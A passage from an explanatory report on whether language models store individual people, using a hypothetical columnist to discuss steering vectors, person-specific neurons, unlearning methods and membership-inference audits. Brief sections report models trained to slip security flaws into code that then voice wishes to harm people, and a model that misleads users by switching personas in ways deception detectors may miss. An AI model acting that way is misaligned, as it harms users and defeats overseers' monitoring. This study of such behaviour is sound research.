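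Some researchers have computed directions for real individuals. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) compares the activations produced by a user's past writing with those for neutral text on the same tasks, and uses the difference as that user's style direction. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) uses a short writing sample to compute a direction for each aspect of an author's style, then merges them. Because both methods start from supplied writing, they would give a direction even for a columnist who published her first piece yesterday, so having a direction for someone doesn't show that the model already contained a persona of them.

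More than one such direction may work. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared directions from two methods and found them almost perpendicular, although they reproduced authors' styles about equally well. A more telling test, which the paper leaves to future work, would be to compute one direction from half of Orrock's columns and another from the other half, then check whether the two are closer to each other than to the directions for other columnists. If they were, that would show that her style has a consistent direction in the model's activations, but the model could still have learned every element of it from other people.

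### Switching off Barack Obama

Selective removal would be stronger evidence. If a component is specific to one person, switching it off should impair the model's imitation or knowledge of that person but not of similar people.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, did this for facts. They gave Qwen2.5-7B many short phrases about each of 200 famous people, places and other things, such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and looked for the single neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each name. A neuron here is one unit in the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For 99% of the names, the neuron they found was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

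They then reversed the output of Obama's neuron and tripled it. On a scale where 1 is normal recall and 0 is what the model would produce for an unknown name, recall about Obama fell to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. The model could still write fluently. They also replaced names in questions with an X and activated the matching neuron. The right answer was then among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63% of the questions it could answer when given the name, compared with 2% when they activated a different name's neuron. Most misspellings of Obama's name activated the same neuron.

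This is the best evidence so far that a general model can have a component specific to one real person, but it is limited. Only 26 of the 48 neurons for people passed the removal test. Thor's and Krishna's passed, while George W. Bush's and Mark Twain's failed. The neuron for Helen of Troy was the same as the one for the city of Troy. In other families of models, the effects were much weaker and less consistent. The model also has only about half a million such neurons, so it could not have a separate one for everybody on the web, and Orrock is unlikely to have one.

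Yona and colleagues describe the neuron as an access point to facts stored elsewhere, so losing the one for Obama would make facts about him hard to retrieve without erasing them. Some methods for erasing named people from a model rely on similar activation signatures. The experiment tested only facts, not whether the model could still write a speech in Obama's manner.

A full test for Orrock would use half of the prompts about her to look for a candidate component, switch it off, and use the other half to measure facts, style and opinions separately. The tester would take the same measurements for Desmond Pell and several other seaside columnists, and would also switch off random components of the same size.

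- If only the Orrock results get worse, the component is specific to her.
- If Pell's get worse too, the component probably represents local columnists.
- If nothing changes, the tester may have picked the wrong component, or the model may have several routes to the same information.

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment at the level of groups. Switching off the neurons associated with one culture mainly made the model worse at predicting text about that culture, and switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

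### Choosing the Assistant

Marks and colleagues combine much of this research in their persona selection model. They propose that a model learns to simulate many real and fictional characters in pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users then mostly deal with.

Some of the evidence comes from training models to slip security flaws into code. These models may also start expressing a wish to harm people. On this account, the training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would write such code, and that character is often malicious. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, this side effect disappears, because an obliging character would write it too. Researchers found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after this kind of training. The same feature responds to quotations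 from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

In another experiment, closer to the question about individuals, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of this. A model can therefore learn to behave as a named character from descriptions of that character. Similarly, articles about Orrock's hatred of hedges might teach a model to complain about hedges in her name, even if it had never processed her columns.

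Except for Pangolin, a character with one habit and no past, this evidence concerns traits and types. Marks and colleagues claim that models also simulate particular real people, but this still rests mainly on their argument about continuing Obama's speeches. The word "selection" also suggests that the characters already exist in finished form, while the same evidence fits a model that composes each character as it runs.

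Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their account explains. They warn that researchers may find features left over from pre-training easier to interpret than features created by later training, which would make the evidence for the account look stronger than it is. One of their own results also fits the account awkwardly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a *user* flips a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and let it continue the user's text. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across fifty such messages, the version without assistant training usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written as the user. Possibly the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters,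 or the model has acquired preferences of its own, separate from any character. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier training after pre-training could make their account less complete.

### What auditors can watch for

If harmful behaviour comes from familiar traits, an auditor can look for those traits in the activations. Anthropic already does this before releasing models, using detectors for a chosen set of traits that includes deception. Lu and colleagues set a minimum for activations along the Assistant Axis and raised any that fell below it back to that level. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that ask a model to play a dangerous character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

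A detector can still miss things. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the standard method finds no direction, although a direction taken from a related fine-tuned model works. An auditor who finds no direction for a trait therefore can't conclude that the model lacks it. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that normally simulates Alice, who is well informed, but switches to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever someone asks about the 2024 Olympics. The user is misled even though neither character lies, so a detector for deception might not detect anything.

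Trait detectors also do not produce a list of the characters a model could play. Lu and colleagues say that their list of 275 characters is probably incomplete. They also worked with 240 traits, and if each could only be present or absent, there would be more than 10⁷² combinations. Very different characters can also give nearly the same reading. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon led to more harmful answers.

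In Lu and colleagues' conversations, requests for a particular author's voice were among the things that moved models away from the Assistant. A monitor might therefore react to a request for an Orrock column, but it would probably react the same way to a request for a column by an invented writer with her temper. To find out whether the model holds anything about Orrock herself, the auditor would have to think of her first and test her name.

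## Can one person be removed from a trained model?

If such a test shows that a model contains information about Orrock, she may ask its developer to remove it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developer had never trained it on certain data. The results are also evidence about whether the model stored her as a separate item, since a developer should be able to remove a separate item without changing much else in the model.

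### Exact and approximate unlearning

Retraining the model without Orrock's data is certain to remove it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes this the standard for exact unlearning. Training is partly random, so an exact method must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Matching a retrained model's answers on a list of test questions is not enough. In the terms of the EDPB's draft guidelines, exact unlearning replaces A(D) with A(D′).

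Retraining can take less computation if developers plan for it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called SISA, in which the developer divides the data into parts and saves copies of the model trained on different parts. After a removal request, retraining starts from a copy that never processed the data to be removed. This would not help Orrock unless the developer had kept her columns together, since a random division would put some of them in every part. Researchers have also mostly applied the scheme to fine-tuning rather than pre-training.

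Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. Most methods look for weights that minimise a sum of this form:

λ₁ × (what remains of the forget set) + λ₂ × (error on text to keep) + λ₃ × (distance from the original weights)

The forget set contains the texts that the model should unlearn, and the λs weight the three aims. Methods differ mainly in how they define the first term.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by raising −log p, instead of lowering it, for the tokens in the forget set, where p is the probability the model gives each token. This quantity has no upper limit. Cutting a token's probability from 100% to 1% raises −log p by 4.6, and cutting it from 1% to 0.01% raises −log p by another 4.6. So the objective keeps improving long after the text has become unlikely, while the changes to the model damage everything else.

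**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) puts a brake on this. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and calculates r, the probability that the changing model gives to a forget-set text divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. The first term becomes

(2 ÷ β) × log(1 + r^β),

where β is a setting. This multiplies the push on the weights by 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β). With β = 1, that factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before, and 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable.

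**Model editing** treats part of each layer as a lookup table. A pattern of activations for "Jackie Chan's birthplace" goes in, and a pattern that leads to "Hong Kong" comes out. In the version that Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) use in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, W stands for the table's weights, and the editor looks for the change Δ that minimises

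‖(W + Δ)K_f − M_f‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K_r − M_r‖².

K_f contains the inputs for facts about the person, and M_f contains the outputs that would lead to an answer such as "I don't know". K_r and M_r contain the inputs and existing outputs for other facts, which should stay unchanged. Once M_f is known, a formula gives Δ directly.

**Suppressing representations** means finding a direction in the model's activations associated with the person, as researchers do for traits, and shrinking the activations' component along it. If a layer's activations are (3, 4) and the person's direction is (1, 0), full suppression turns them into (0, 4). Suppression doesn't change the weights, so the developer must then train the model to behave the same way without the intervention.

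### A person is not a list of texts

A developer who wants a model to forget one column can put its seven hundred words in the forget set, but there is no complete list of texts to include for Orrock herself. Her own columns belong in the set, but the model may have learned about her quarrel from the blog or a reader's letter, and it can reproduce the fact in wording that appears in none of these texts. Qiu and colleagues note that researchers usually turn a request about a person into a set of sample texts. The result then depends on how well the samples cover what the model has learned about that person.

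Facts about the columnist are also facts about other people. Her 2014 quarrel with the harbour board is part of the board's history, so a model that has lost it will be wrong about the board. If the developer keeps the quarrel for that reason, a user may be able to identify her by asking which columnist the board fell out with. Removing a passage rarely causes this difficulty, because a model can lose the exact wording of a column and still retain everything the column reported.

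### Invented authors and famous people

Two benchmarks from 2024 supply most of the tests still in use. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, TOFU, as 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, twenty for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, a second model fine-tuned without the ones to be forgotten is a real A(D′). TOFU's main measure, forget quality, is the probability of seeing at least as large a difference between the answers of this model and the one that was made to forget if the two behaved alike. A value near 0 means a statistical test can easily tell them apart. A separate score, model utility, covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

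TOFU's weakness is that its fictional authors enter the model late, through fine-tuning, and in one format. RWKU uses real public figures, whom models learned about in pre-training. It tests recall with fill-in-the-blank sentences from a person's Wikipedia page, direct questions, and prompts designed to get around the unlearning. The score is the share of the reference answer that the model's answer contains. Other questions cover "neighbours", closely related facts that the model should keep. Unlike TOFU, RWKU has no A(D′) for comparison, because nobody has a leading model trained without text about a particular public figure, such as Jackie Chan.

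Han and colleagues used RWKU to remove 100 people from Llama 3 8B, one at a time. They noticed that editing each fact separately produced conflicting changes and left some wordings of a fact intact. Their method collects facts about the person from Wikidata, rewords them, and keeps the roughly seventy most informative prompts per person. It adds a penalty that makes the edits for all the prompts point the same way.

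| Method | Recall about the person | Recall about neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| Editing without the penalty (MEMIT) | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| Consistency-aware editing | 15.9 | 72.2 |

Consistency-aware editing removed most of the model's recall about the person and barely changed its score on a broad test of general knowledge (65.7 before, 65.4 after). But the model lost a fifth of its recall about neighbours. Han and colleagues report that the method works less well when a prompt does not mention the person's name.

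They also removed five people in succession. Recall about those already removed stayed low, but some removals also lowered recall about people who had not yet been removed. Removing Bruce Lee lowered recall about Jackie Chan from 0.79 to 0.57, and removing Chan then lowered recall about the next person, identified only as Warren, from 0.76 to 0.26. Recall about the last person, Christina, was hardly affected. The model may represent Lee and Chan in overlapping ways because both are martial arts stars, but the drop for Warren is harder to explain unless the edits were simply damaging the model.

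### Taking away more than the name

A model can stop mentioning somebody and still be full of them. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, try to deal with this in a method called ERUF:

1. Compute a direction for the person, called their "signature", from prompts about them and prompts about other people.
2. While the model runs, shrink the part of the activations that lies along the signature whenever it is unusually large.
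3. Train an adapter to reproduce the resulting answers, with penalties for giving the old facts or the person's name.

On TOFU, ERUF reached a forget quality of 0.99 with no loss of utility, compared with 0.29 for NPO and practically zero for gradient ascent. This was a single run, and a high forget quality means only that the test found no difference.

The more informative experiment asked Llama 3.1 8B about real people in roundabout ways. These are the percentages of attempts that recovered information about the person:

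| Type of prompt | Before | After ERUF |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a profile | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Another name for the person | 88.9% | 22.5% |
| A description without the name | 69.7% | 21.3% |
| A clue about a relationship | 79.0% | 15.5% |
| Another language | 84.5% | 32.8% |
| All types, including others | 63.9% | 20.2% |

Recovery rates under four rival methods were between 54% and 75%, in three cases higher than before unlearning. ERUF clearly affected more than the name, but one in five recovery attempts still succeeded.

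Mahmood and colleagues also added up the probability that the model gave, at the start of its answers, to words associated with the person. In a Llama model with about 3 billion weights, ERUF eliminated every mention of the names, so the removal would have looked complete from the answers alone, but this total probability tripled.

ERUF did worse on questions that other researchers wrote. For four singers who also appear in RWKU, recall fell from 0.74 to 0.36 on direct questions, but only from 0.79 to 0.60 on gap-filling questions. Taylor Swift's gap-filling score fell from 0.90 to 0.80. The method also suppressed information about related musicians it wasn't meant to remove.

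### Unlearning from a name

Most methods need a forget set, so a person who wants private information removed must first send that information to the company. The company cannot easily tell whether the file contains somebody else's information. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person supply only a name or a short description. Its method, MAGE, prompts the model about the person ten times, keeps the people and things that appear in at least two answers, and prompts the model about those in turn. It then uses the resulting network to write questions and answers for the forget set, and others about neighbours in the network for the model to keep.

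For eight famous people, combining MAGE with NPO cut Llama 2 7B's recall about the person by about half, from 0.68 to 0.33. It also cut recall about the person's neighbours by about two-fifths, from 0.69 to 0.40.

Many of the answers that a model writes this way are false. Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of correct answers from none to all, and with gradient ascent the result hardly changed. The training therefore probably weakens whatever the model tends to produce in connection with the name, true or not. If it deleted individual facts instead, a forget set containing only errors should have had much less effect.

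The method also cannot find information that the person's name does not prompt the model to produce. For one of TOFU's invented authors, it recovered the birthplace, the genre and some of the books, but not the author's gender or the parents' occupations. Such a search could miss text like the biography of Holly Black that ChatGPT produced when researchers had it repeat the word "book".

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, let the company delete the person's data at once and unlearn afterwards. Their method, RELOAD, relies on the fact that gradients add up. A gradient is the direction in which a set of data pushes the weights, so

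push from the forgotten data = push from all the data − push from the retained data.

At the end of training, the developer saves the total push from all the data on each weight. If that total is 5.0 for one weight and the retained data account for 4.7, the missing data must account for 0.3. After a removal request, RELOAD takes one step against the missing data's calculated push, resets the weights it links most closely to that data, and fine-tunes the model on the retained data. On Llama 2 7B, this took under eight minutes and changed less than 7% of the weights.

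The developer must have saved the total beforehand. Another problem is that Orrock's columns make up less than a millionth of a large training set, whereas TOFU's forget sets make up at least 1% of the fine-tuning data. Their effect would be the difference between two enormous, almost equal numbers, so a tiny error in either would swamp it.

### Forgotten names that come back

Developers keep training their models after unlearning, and harmless new material can bring back what a model seemed to have lost. Yoon and colleagues repeated some earlier experiments with equal amounts of training and found that the subject of the new material mattered much less than earlier researchers had thought. Meaningless filler text restored answers to Harry Potter questions about as well as passages about Harry Potter did.

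They then made a model forget ten of TOFU's authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. Further training on other facts about the same ten authors restored few or none of the names. Training on questions about the names of different authors, phrased the same way, restored many more. The new material did not contain the forgotten names, and only an exact full name counted as correct, so the names must have survived in the weights.

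Syntax matters because the model had mainly unlearned a sentence pattern. One answer says that the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Most of that sentence is a formula repeated for every author. Unlearning made the words of the formula improbable but affected the name much less, and training on similar sentences made the formula probable again.

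Yoon and colleagues largely prevented this by rewording the questions in the forget set before unlearning. With no fixed formula to suppress, the training had to act on the names themselves. After fifty steps of unlearning, the names did not return, and the model kept more of what it knew about the other authors. They tested this mainly on invented authors, whose facts all come in one format. Facts about real people come in thousands of formats, which are harder to cover but may also make unlearning less likely to target just one.

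### Style, voice and judgement

All of these results concern facts. No study appears to have tested whether unlearning a real writer removes their style or judgement from a general language model. The nearest work deals with traits, fictional characters, particular books and recorded voices.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Persona Unlearning* why removing texts may not be enough. They used NPO to make a model forget a set of impolite replies. The longest stretch of those replies that it could still complete shrank by about four-fifths, but its score for having lost the impoliteness rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100, because it could still write new insults. Gradient ascent scored 73.7, but only because the model had broken down, and judges could assess just 19 of its 250 replies. Similarly, a model that had forgotten Orrock's columns might still write in her manner.

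They tested their own method on impoliteness and sycophancy, traits that millions of people share. The method acts on the trait's direction in the activations and pulls the rest of the activations towards those of a polite reply to the same question. It removed impoliteness completely on the standard test and the answers were good, but general ability fell from 68.7 to 63.8. Sycophancy was harder to remove, and its forgetting score dropped from 99.5 to 75.5 when the testers could rephrase their request five times.

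Characters are closer to individuals. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Personas*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to play fifteen roles, including Fred Flintstone, and then used NPO to remove two of them. The model had three adapters, with a router that decides how much each contributes. In the ordinary version, any one adapter did about as well as all three together, so none of them belonged to a particular role. Zeng and colleagues therefore built a second version whose training pushes the roles apart. Another model scored knowledge, emotion and personality separately, from 0 to 10. The personality scores were:

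| Stage | Removed roles | Kept roles |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the roles | 7.15 | 7.16 |
| Ordinary version, trained | 7.43 | 7.38 |
| Ordinary version, after removal | 2.44 | 7.60 |
| Separated version, trained | 7.64 | 7.50 |
| Separated version, after removal | 0.34 | 7.65 |

Separating the roles made removal much more thorough, and the knowledge scores fell along with the personality scores. But exact unlearning of the role training would have produced a score of about 7, as the first row shows, because the model could already play these characters fairly well before that training. A score of 0.34 is far below that, and one of the replies suggests why. Asked about New York as Alvy Singer, the narrator of *Annie Hall*, the model answered, "It's just nothing, it's nothing". The model had stopped working for this character, which a user would notice at once.

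For books, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that NPO made the model's outputs less similar to the forgotten passages in writing style and narrative voice. Similarity fell from nearly 1 to between 0.25 and 0.35 in both English and Dutch, though some outputs still came very close to the originals. The study compared outputs with passages on which the model had been fine-tuned, so it did not test whether the model could still write in the same style about something new.

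Speech is the one area where researchers try to remove the manner of real individuals. Many speech models can copy a voice from a short recording that the user supplies. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) defines forgetting a speaker as responding to that person's recording with a different voice that varies, so that nobody can trace it back. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) does this by steering the activations while the model runs, and its method also works for people whose voices were never in the training data. The method stops the product from imitating those people, which is what the fourth view requires, but it cannot be removing them from the weights, because they were not there.

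### Two readings of a failed removal

Unlearning may fail because the model never stored the person as a separate item. In that case, it has no distinct Orrock to delete, just as a dictionary has no page for each novelist who used its words. The other explanation is that she is stored in the model, but spread thinly over many weights, and remains there after the attempt fails.

The returning names favour the second explanation, at least for facts. If a name comes back after training on material that does not contain it, the model must have stored it somewhere. The damage to neighbours is more ambiguous. It could occur because people share their representation with others, because each person has a distinct trace that overlaps with other traces, or because the method is clumsy. Yoon and colleagues' rewording suggests that clumsiness was the problem in their case, since a better forget set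 turned a failure into a near success with the same model and authors. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence about how a model stores people.

The two explanations are also compatible if the model represents Orrock as shared traits plus a few stored facts. Unlearning might then cut the connection between her name and her combination of traits without changing the traits. Her name would produce a generic columnist, but a good description of her would still produce something like her. A supporter of the retrieval view could object that her persona can still be extracted. On the third view, the removal might be a complete success, because a model trained without her data could imitate her equally well from the same description.

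This gives a better target than making the model fail. In the invented example, the model predicted 62% of Orrock's opinions when trained with her data and 55% when trained without it, so successful unlearning would bring the score down to about 55%. A method that brought it down to 20% would have overshot, and the model's unusually frequent errors about one columnist would draw attention to her.

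### Deleting an adapter, or leaving her out

An adapter trained on Orrock is much easier to remove. Detaching it restores the general model's exact earlier weights, including whatever they already held about her. Deleting the file then removes the adapter permanently, provided nobody else has a copy. ERUF also produces an adapter, but this one makes the model forget a person, so anyone who receives it as a separate file can detach it and restore the information about that person.

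Leaving Orrock's data out before training works for style and judgement as well as facts, and it doesn't require finding where the model would have stored them. The developer still has to decide which data is hers, which is as difficult here as in the with-and-without comparison. For a model that already exists, the most a developer can honestly offer her is to suppress what it can find, test the result with prompts that avoid her name, repeat the tests after each later round of training, and leave her columns out of the next model's training data.

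## Can an auditor tell generic training from individual replication?

Orrock may not want to take the company's word for this. Suppose three auditors try to find out whether a model has only learned from columnists in general or can replicate her in particular. The query auditor can send prompts to the finished product and read the answers. The weights auditor has a copy of the model and can run it on a private computer. The records auditor works inside the company and can also read the training data and logs and the marketing plans.

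The records auditor can look up whether the company used Orrock's columns. The other two have to infer it from the model's behaviour, usually by membership inference.

### Guessing what a model trained on

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, set out the basic task of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data, using access to the model's outputs. They tried it on hospital discharge records and other data. Membership in a hospital's training data is itself sensitive because, as KC and colleagues point out, anyone who learns that a person's record helped to train the hospital's model also learns that the person was a patient.

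A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than other text. But any model can predict a column full of clichés, so the strongest tests use reference models, which the tester trains on similar data, some with the column and some without. If the model under test has an average prediction error of L on the column, the test calculates

Λ = (probability of an error of L with the column in training) ÷ (probability of an error of L without it).

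Suppose the reference models average 2.95 with the column and 3.00 without it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model under test scores 2.90, Λ is about 1.45. An auditor who started out 50% sure that the company used the column should now be 59% sure.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to measure how well membership inference, which tests whether a document was in the training data, works at scale. Their score was the chance that the test ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing. When a model made one pass through about twenty tokens of text per weight, a standard recipe for efficient training, the score stayed below 0.7. It was 0.55 for the largest model, which had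 a billion weights. Ten passes through the data raised the score for a smaller model from 0.57 to 0.80.

Verdicts on single documents were unstable. For many documents the test was right about half the time, and retraining with the data in a different order could reverse the verdict. Even of the 1,000 documents the test flagged most confidently, only 713 had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Evidence of that strength multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If only one candidate in ten had been in the training data, an auditor would be about 22% sure that a flagged candidate was one of them.

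Nobody outside the leading companies can train even one reference model as large as the model Orrock is complaining about. Tests that don't use reference models need less compute, but Hayes and colleagues note that they often do no better than guessing.

### The missing false alarm rate

Orrock would need more than a high score to convince a judge. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this kind of proof also requires knowing how often the test would flag a model that was not trained on the person's data. To measure that, someone would have to train the model repeatedly without her data, and outsiders can't do this because they don't know what else was in the training data and don't have the money.

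Testers often measure false alarms on text written after training ended. But Orrock's newer columns mention a new harbourmaster and this winter's storms, and a model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Comparing columns from just before and just after the cutoff makes the two groups more alike, but it limits the test to a few weeks of her work. The company may also have last copied the newspaper's website a year before the cutoff, in which case the earlier group may not be in the training data either.

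Unpublished drafts are a flawed comparison, even though the model cannot have trained on them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary case in which J. K. Rowling draws her hero's name at random and could equally well have drawn "Leo Osborne". A model trained on the web without the novels would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter", because so many other people have written about him. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in Orrock's case, since the unfriendly blog quotes her published columns but not her drafts.

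Similar writers cause false alarms too. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests frequently flag records that merely resemble training records. A test might flag an unpublished column by Desmond Pell if the model had trained on forty others like it.

Orrock could run a sound test of whether the company trained on her work, but she would have to prepare it before the company collects her columns. She could hide a random nine-digit number, known as a canary, in the code of a web page. A model that had not trained on the page would be no more likely to favor her number than any other. If a model ranks her number among the k most probable out of n possible numbers, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most k ÷ n, or 1% for a place in the top ten out of a thousand. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which spread a random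 signal through the choice of words, and the extraction of long passages. A canary would show that the company used the page, but not that the model had learned anything about how Orrock writes.

### Nine hundred weak clues

A test that is nearly useless on one column may work when its results are averaged over nine hundred. The test scored 0.55 per column on the largest model that Hayes and colleagues trained. If its results follow a bell curve, that score means training on a column shifts the result by about 0.18 standard deviations. An auditor who compares the average for Orrock's nine hundred columns with the average for nine hundred columns from outside the training data would then expect a difference of 3.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in ten thousand attempts.

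But averaging reduces only random error. If her columns were 0.18 standard deviations easier to predict for another reason, such as their age, an auditor using the same calculation would just as confidently accuse a company that had never used them.

Several recent methods pool evidence in this way. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate what share of a person's images a company used. They make comparison images by reworking the originals with a different type of generator, then pass the originals through part of that generator so that both sets carry the same artefacts. For one image model, the estimated share was off by about six percentage points on average. They did not test the method on collections that the developer had not used at all, so it cannot yet be used to clear a developer.

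For text, *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes a pooled test that needs only the model's written answers, provided the auditor can lightly fine-tune the model on some of the suspected data. *LexiMark* (2025) reduces the number of texts needed by substituting words before publication, though a columnist might object to those changes.

The task in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (2026) is closer to the persona question. An imaginary news organisation, Alder Press, tests a model on articles that were not in the training data to find out whether other Alder Press articles were. For Orrock, the auditor would test the model on her unpublished columns. A positive result would show that training on her published work had changed how the model handles her unpublished work. That change could still reflect her subjects more than her style, so the auditor would need other people's columns about the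 harbour as a control.

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) tests whether a model trained on any data about a named person, without relying on particular documents. Its best method gives the model the person's name and twenty related names, asks who the person is, and repeats the question with the related names in different orders. Consistent answers suggest that the model trained on data about the person. On a model with about seven billion weights, the method was right 93% of the time.

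The choice of controls may explain much of that figure. Each real person's twenty clues came from their own Wikipedia page. The invented people had names spliced from two real ones, and each of their clues came from a different, unrelated page. Given a list of chess players and tournaments, a model could consistently answer "a chess player" about someone it had no information on. An invented name with clues from a single page would be a fairer control.

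### Used but not reproduced

Correctly identifying a document as training data reveals little about whether the model can output it. Hayes and colleagues ran the standard fifty-token extraction test on the 713 documents they had correctly flagged as training data. Even the easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. On the third view, the membership test had detected that these documents changed the model, but on the retrieval view the model did not contain them.

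Membership tests might still help an auditor tell a recalled passage from an invented one. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) had a small open model write twenty continuations for each of 1,000 passages from its training data. Choosing the continuation with the highest probability under the model gave the right text 50.8% of the time, and the best of ten membership tests gave it 51.0% of the time. About half of the top choices were wrong, even though the benchmark's designers had picked passages that were fairly easy to extract.

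The tests were somewhat more useful for deciding whether to believe a top choice. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong top choices, the best test accepted 41% of the right ones, compared with 37% for plain probability. An auditor who has obtained a plausible Orrock sentence should therefore look for it in her published columns before concluding that the model memorized it.

### What each auditor can establish

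| Auditor | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The product gives facts, wording or a manner specific to Orrock | Whether the weights, a web search or a hidden instruction supplied them |
| Weights | The weights alone supply them | Whether the model learned them from her columns or from other people's texts |
| Records | Which of her columns the company used, and whether it labelled them with her name or fine-tuned on them | How the full-sized model would behave without them |

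A company can limit how many questions the query auditor asks, but a determined attacker can get around such limits. Brännvall and colleagues mention campaigns that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges in trying to copy one provider's model. An auditor with one account may therefore underestimate what others can obtain.

The weights auditor can run as many prompts as time allows and read exact probabilities. For membership inference, these abilities are most of the advantage of having the weights, since in an idealised model of training the best possible test uses only the model's error on the text. The weights help more with other attacks. In some cases, researchers have reconstructed much of a classifier's training data from them. The weights auditor can also train the model further and test again, which is useful because later training can change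 what the model outputs, as *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) warns.

The records auditor can search the training data for Orrock's name to check whether the company used the columns that carry it, but still needs a test to find out whether those columns left a trace in the model. The auditor can make that test much fairer by setting aside a random part of the data before training as a comparison group of the same age and kind.

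### When a test finds nothing

Brännvall and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, use "leakage" to mean how much a model's output depends on one person's data, and they divide evidence about it into three types. Formal evidence is a proved bound on leakage that holds for every attack, such as the one differential privacy provides. Empirical evidence comes from trying attacks. A successful attack shows leakage unless chance or a biased test explains the result, but a failed one does not rule out leakage that another attack might detect. Indirect evidence includes documents about the training and warning signs, such as a model doing much better on its training data than on new text. It takes little effort to gather and can support a judgement about leakage, but it does not measure leakage.

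A proved bound limits how much a model can leak, while a successful attack shows that it leaks at least a certain amount. Most large language models have no proved bound, so we can't tell from a failed attack how much they leak, because the attack may have been weak. In one experiment that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attack on a fine-tuned language model identified 18.9% of the training records when the tester's reference data came from the same source as the model's, and 4.9% when the tester used similar data from another source.

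They want auditors to treat such a test as a measuring instrument and report the smallest leakage it can reliably detect, whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate leakage, and how uncertain the result is. Laboratories already work this way. EU drinking water rules, for example, require methods that can measure a substance at 30% of its legal limit or less.

Their main example is a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. An auditor applies it to 1,000 people's training records, one for each person:

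- If the model leaks nothing, the auditor should still expect one flag by chance.
- Three or more flags would occur by chance 8% of the time, and four or more 1.9% of the time. With the usual 5% threshold, the auditor needs four flags to report a problem.
- To have a 95% chance of getting four flags, about seven of the 1,000 people must be exposed, if the test catches every exposed person. If it catches one in ten, about 68 must be.

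So several people could be exposed even when this test shows "no significant leakage", and Orrock could be one of them. Testing 100,000 records lowers the smallest detectable share from 0.67% to 0.036%, which is still 36 people.

The other calculation concerns a test on one person. Suppose the query auditor asks 300 times about Orrock's quarrel with the harbour board and never gets the right year. If the model gives the right year with probability q, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when q is about 1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the same limit.) A passage that the model produces once in a thousand attempts, which Cooper and colleagues still count as memorised, would not appear in 300 attempts 74% of the time.

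The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Repeating one question three hundred times doesn't test other ways of asking it. If an auditor tries thirty wordings ten times each, and the answers depend mostly on the wording, there are effectively about thirty independent trials and the limit is nearer 10%.

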